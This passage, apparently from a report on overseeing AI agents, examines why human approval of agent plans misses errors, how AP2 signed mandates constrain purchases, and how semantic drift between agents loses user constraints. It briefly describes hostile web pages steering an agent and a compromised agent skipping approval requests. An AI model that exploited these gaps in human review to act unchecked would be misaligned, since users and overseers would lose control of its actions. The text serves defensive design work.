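A person reviewing the rebooking plan can check it against what they already know, such as the destination, the meeting time and how much they are willing to pay. They probably can't tell whether a tool's price field includes taxes or whether the plan will work if the flight is full. They also have to notice what the plan leaves out.

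*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people working with an agent as a daily assistant, with different amounts of control over its plans and actions. Not all participants who could edit the plans noticed and corrected an error in the first task. The researchers warn that people can trust a plausible plan more than they should, so participants may have overlooked wrong steps that looked convincing. The agent acted only in a simulation, so mistakes had no real consequences.

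Better presentation may save users time without helping them catch more errors. In three user studies of a computer-use agent, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long record of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. The added confidence could make people less careful.

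*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem with finished work. In a controlled study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no obvious sign. Participants often missed the hidden defects but felt highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Reviewing a plan differs from reviewing code, but a fare limit with the wrong meaning resembles these hidden defects because neither causes a visible failure.

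Approval can still be useful. A person who knows that the meeting is on Thursday can notice that the plan books a flight for Friday, an error no label or formal rule would catch. But the studies give little reason to assume that an approved plan is correct, whether a proof assumes the approval can be trusted or a benchmark counts it as one request. Armesto and Kolb suggest measuring the seconds of human attention each authorized action takes, which would at least distinguish a glance from a careful check.

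### Signed records of what the user approved

A digital signature can show what a user approved and reveal any later change to it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates when agents make purchases. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. The specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes two ways to use them.

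If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign it. For example, the employee would see a particular flight at a particular price. If the user won't be present, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts an open mandate, which AP2 defines as a record of the user's goals and constraints before there is a final cart.
2. A trusted screen shows the constraints to the user, who approves them. The software behind this screen must not use a language model.
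3. The agent finds a purchase and signs a closed mandate for it with its own key. The open mandate names that key, so another agent can't use it.
4. The merchant checks that the purchase meets the user's constraints. The provider of the payment credentials makes a similar check on the payment. Both checks must run in ordinary, deterministic code.

The agent may not use another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous attempt, which should prevent it from making several purchases with one approval. The merchant also signs its terms, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, a specification for using AP2 within the Universal Commerce Protocol, requires the checkout mandate to include that signature, so the two signatures cover the same offer. If the employee and the airline later disagree, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what each side saw.

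These checks could stop an agent from buying a more expensive flight after a hostile web page misleads it. But AP2 doesn't specify how the agent determines what the user wants. If the agent misreads the request, or reads the hostile page before it drafts the open mandate, the constraints themselves may be wrong, and only the user's review can catch the error. If the user signs without noticing a mistake, such as a flight on the wrong day, the record is strong evidence that they approved it.

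A mandate is also limited to constraints that software can test. Anyone who adds a new kind of constraint has to define its format and how to check it. A price limit is easy to test, but "arrive early enough to get to the meeting" is harder because it depends on the route from the airport and perhaps on how much the employee dislikes rushing.

A request may also pass through several agents before anyone acts on it. *Security Considerations for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this. It is a draft written by four people at Huawei and submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The task force has not endorsed the draft, which expires in December 2026.

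Jiang and colleagues distinguish tampering from what they call semantic drift. Suppose the first agent turns the employee's request into "find the cheapest flight that arrives before the meeting", and the second shortens this to "find the cheapest flight". The arrival requirement is lost, even though nobody has forged a message and every signature could be valid.

The draft says systems should link the original request to the instructions derived from it, and check the user's constraints again where the action is carried out. If the request and the instructions no longer match, the system might refuse to act or ask the user to confirm. Serious or irreversible actions need explicit consent. Jiang and colleagues point out that the agent may decide when to ask for approval, so a compromised agent might not ask. AP2 is stronger here because the merchant must see a valid mandate before completing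 the sale. Neither document gives a method for detecting that two instructions mean different things.

### When to ask and how much to show

It is safest to ask the user for missing information before the agent reads anything untrusted, as COBRA does for missing spending limits. But the planner can ask only about gaps it can foresee, such as the missing meeting time.

Asking about every possibility would take the user more time than booking the flight. Armesto and Kolb therefore count unnecessary questions as failures too. In their example, if a fare is within the agent's limit but close to it, the agent can hold the fare and ask the employee before buying. The question is then about a real flight, and the agent can release the hold if the employee refuses.

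This seems a good compromise wherever the early steps are easy to undo. The agent searches and places a hold without asking, then asks before it spends money. However, the later question contains outside information, and if a model writes it after reading the airline's page, an attacker could influence the wording as well as the fare. Xiang and colleagues suggest showing only the changed values to a model that judges changes. Doing the same for the employee would leave less room for persuasion. None of these studies compared asking at different times, so the case for this compromise rests on reasoning rather than measurements.

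A more detailed plan gives software more to enforce, but few people would read CaMeL-NOVA's 213 lines. The user could instead review a short list of the values that matter most, such as the traveller, the arrival time and the fare limit, while the software enforces the full plan. The list should come directly from the fields that the software enforces. If a model writes a separate summary, the summary could give the correct fare limit while the program applies the wrong one, and the user would approve the plan without seeing the error.
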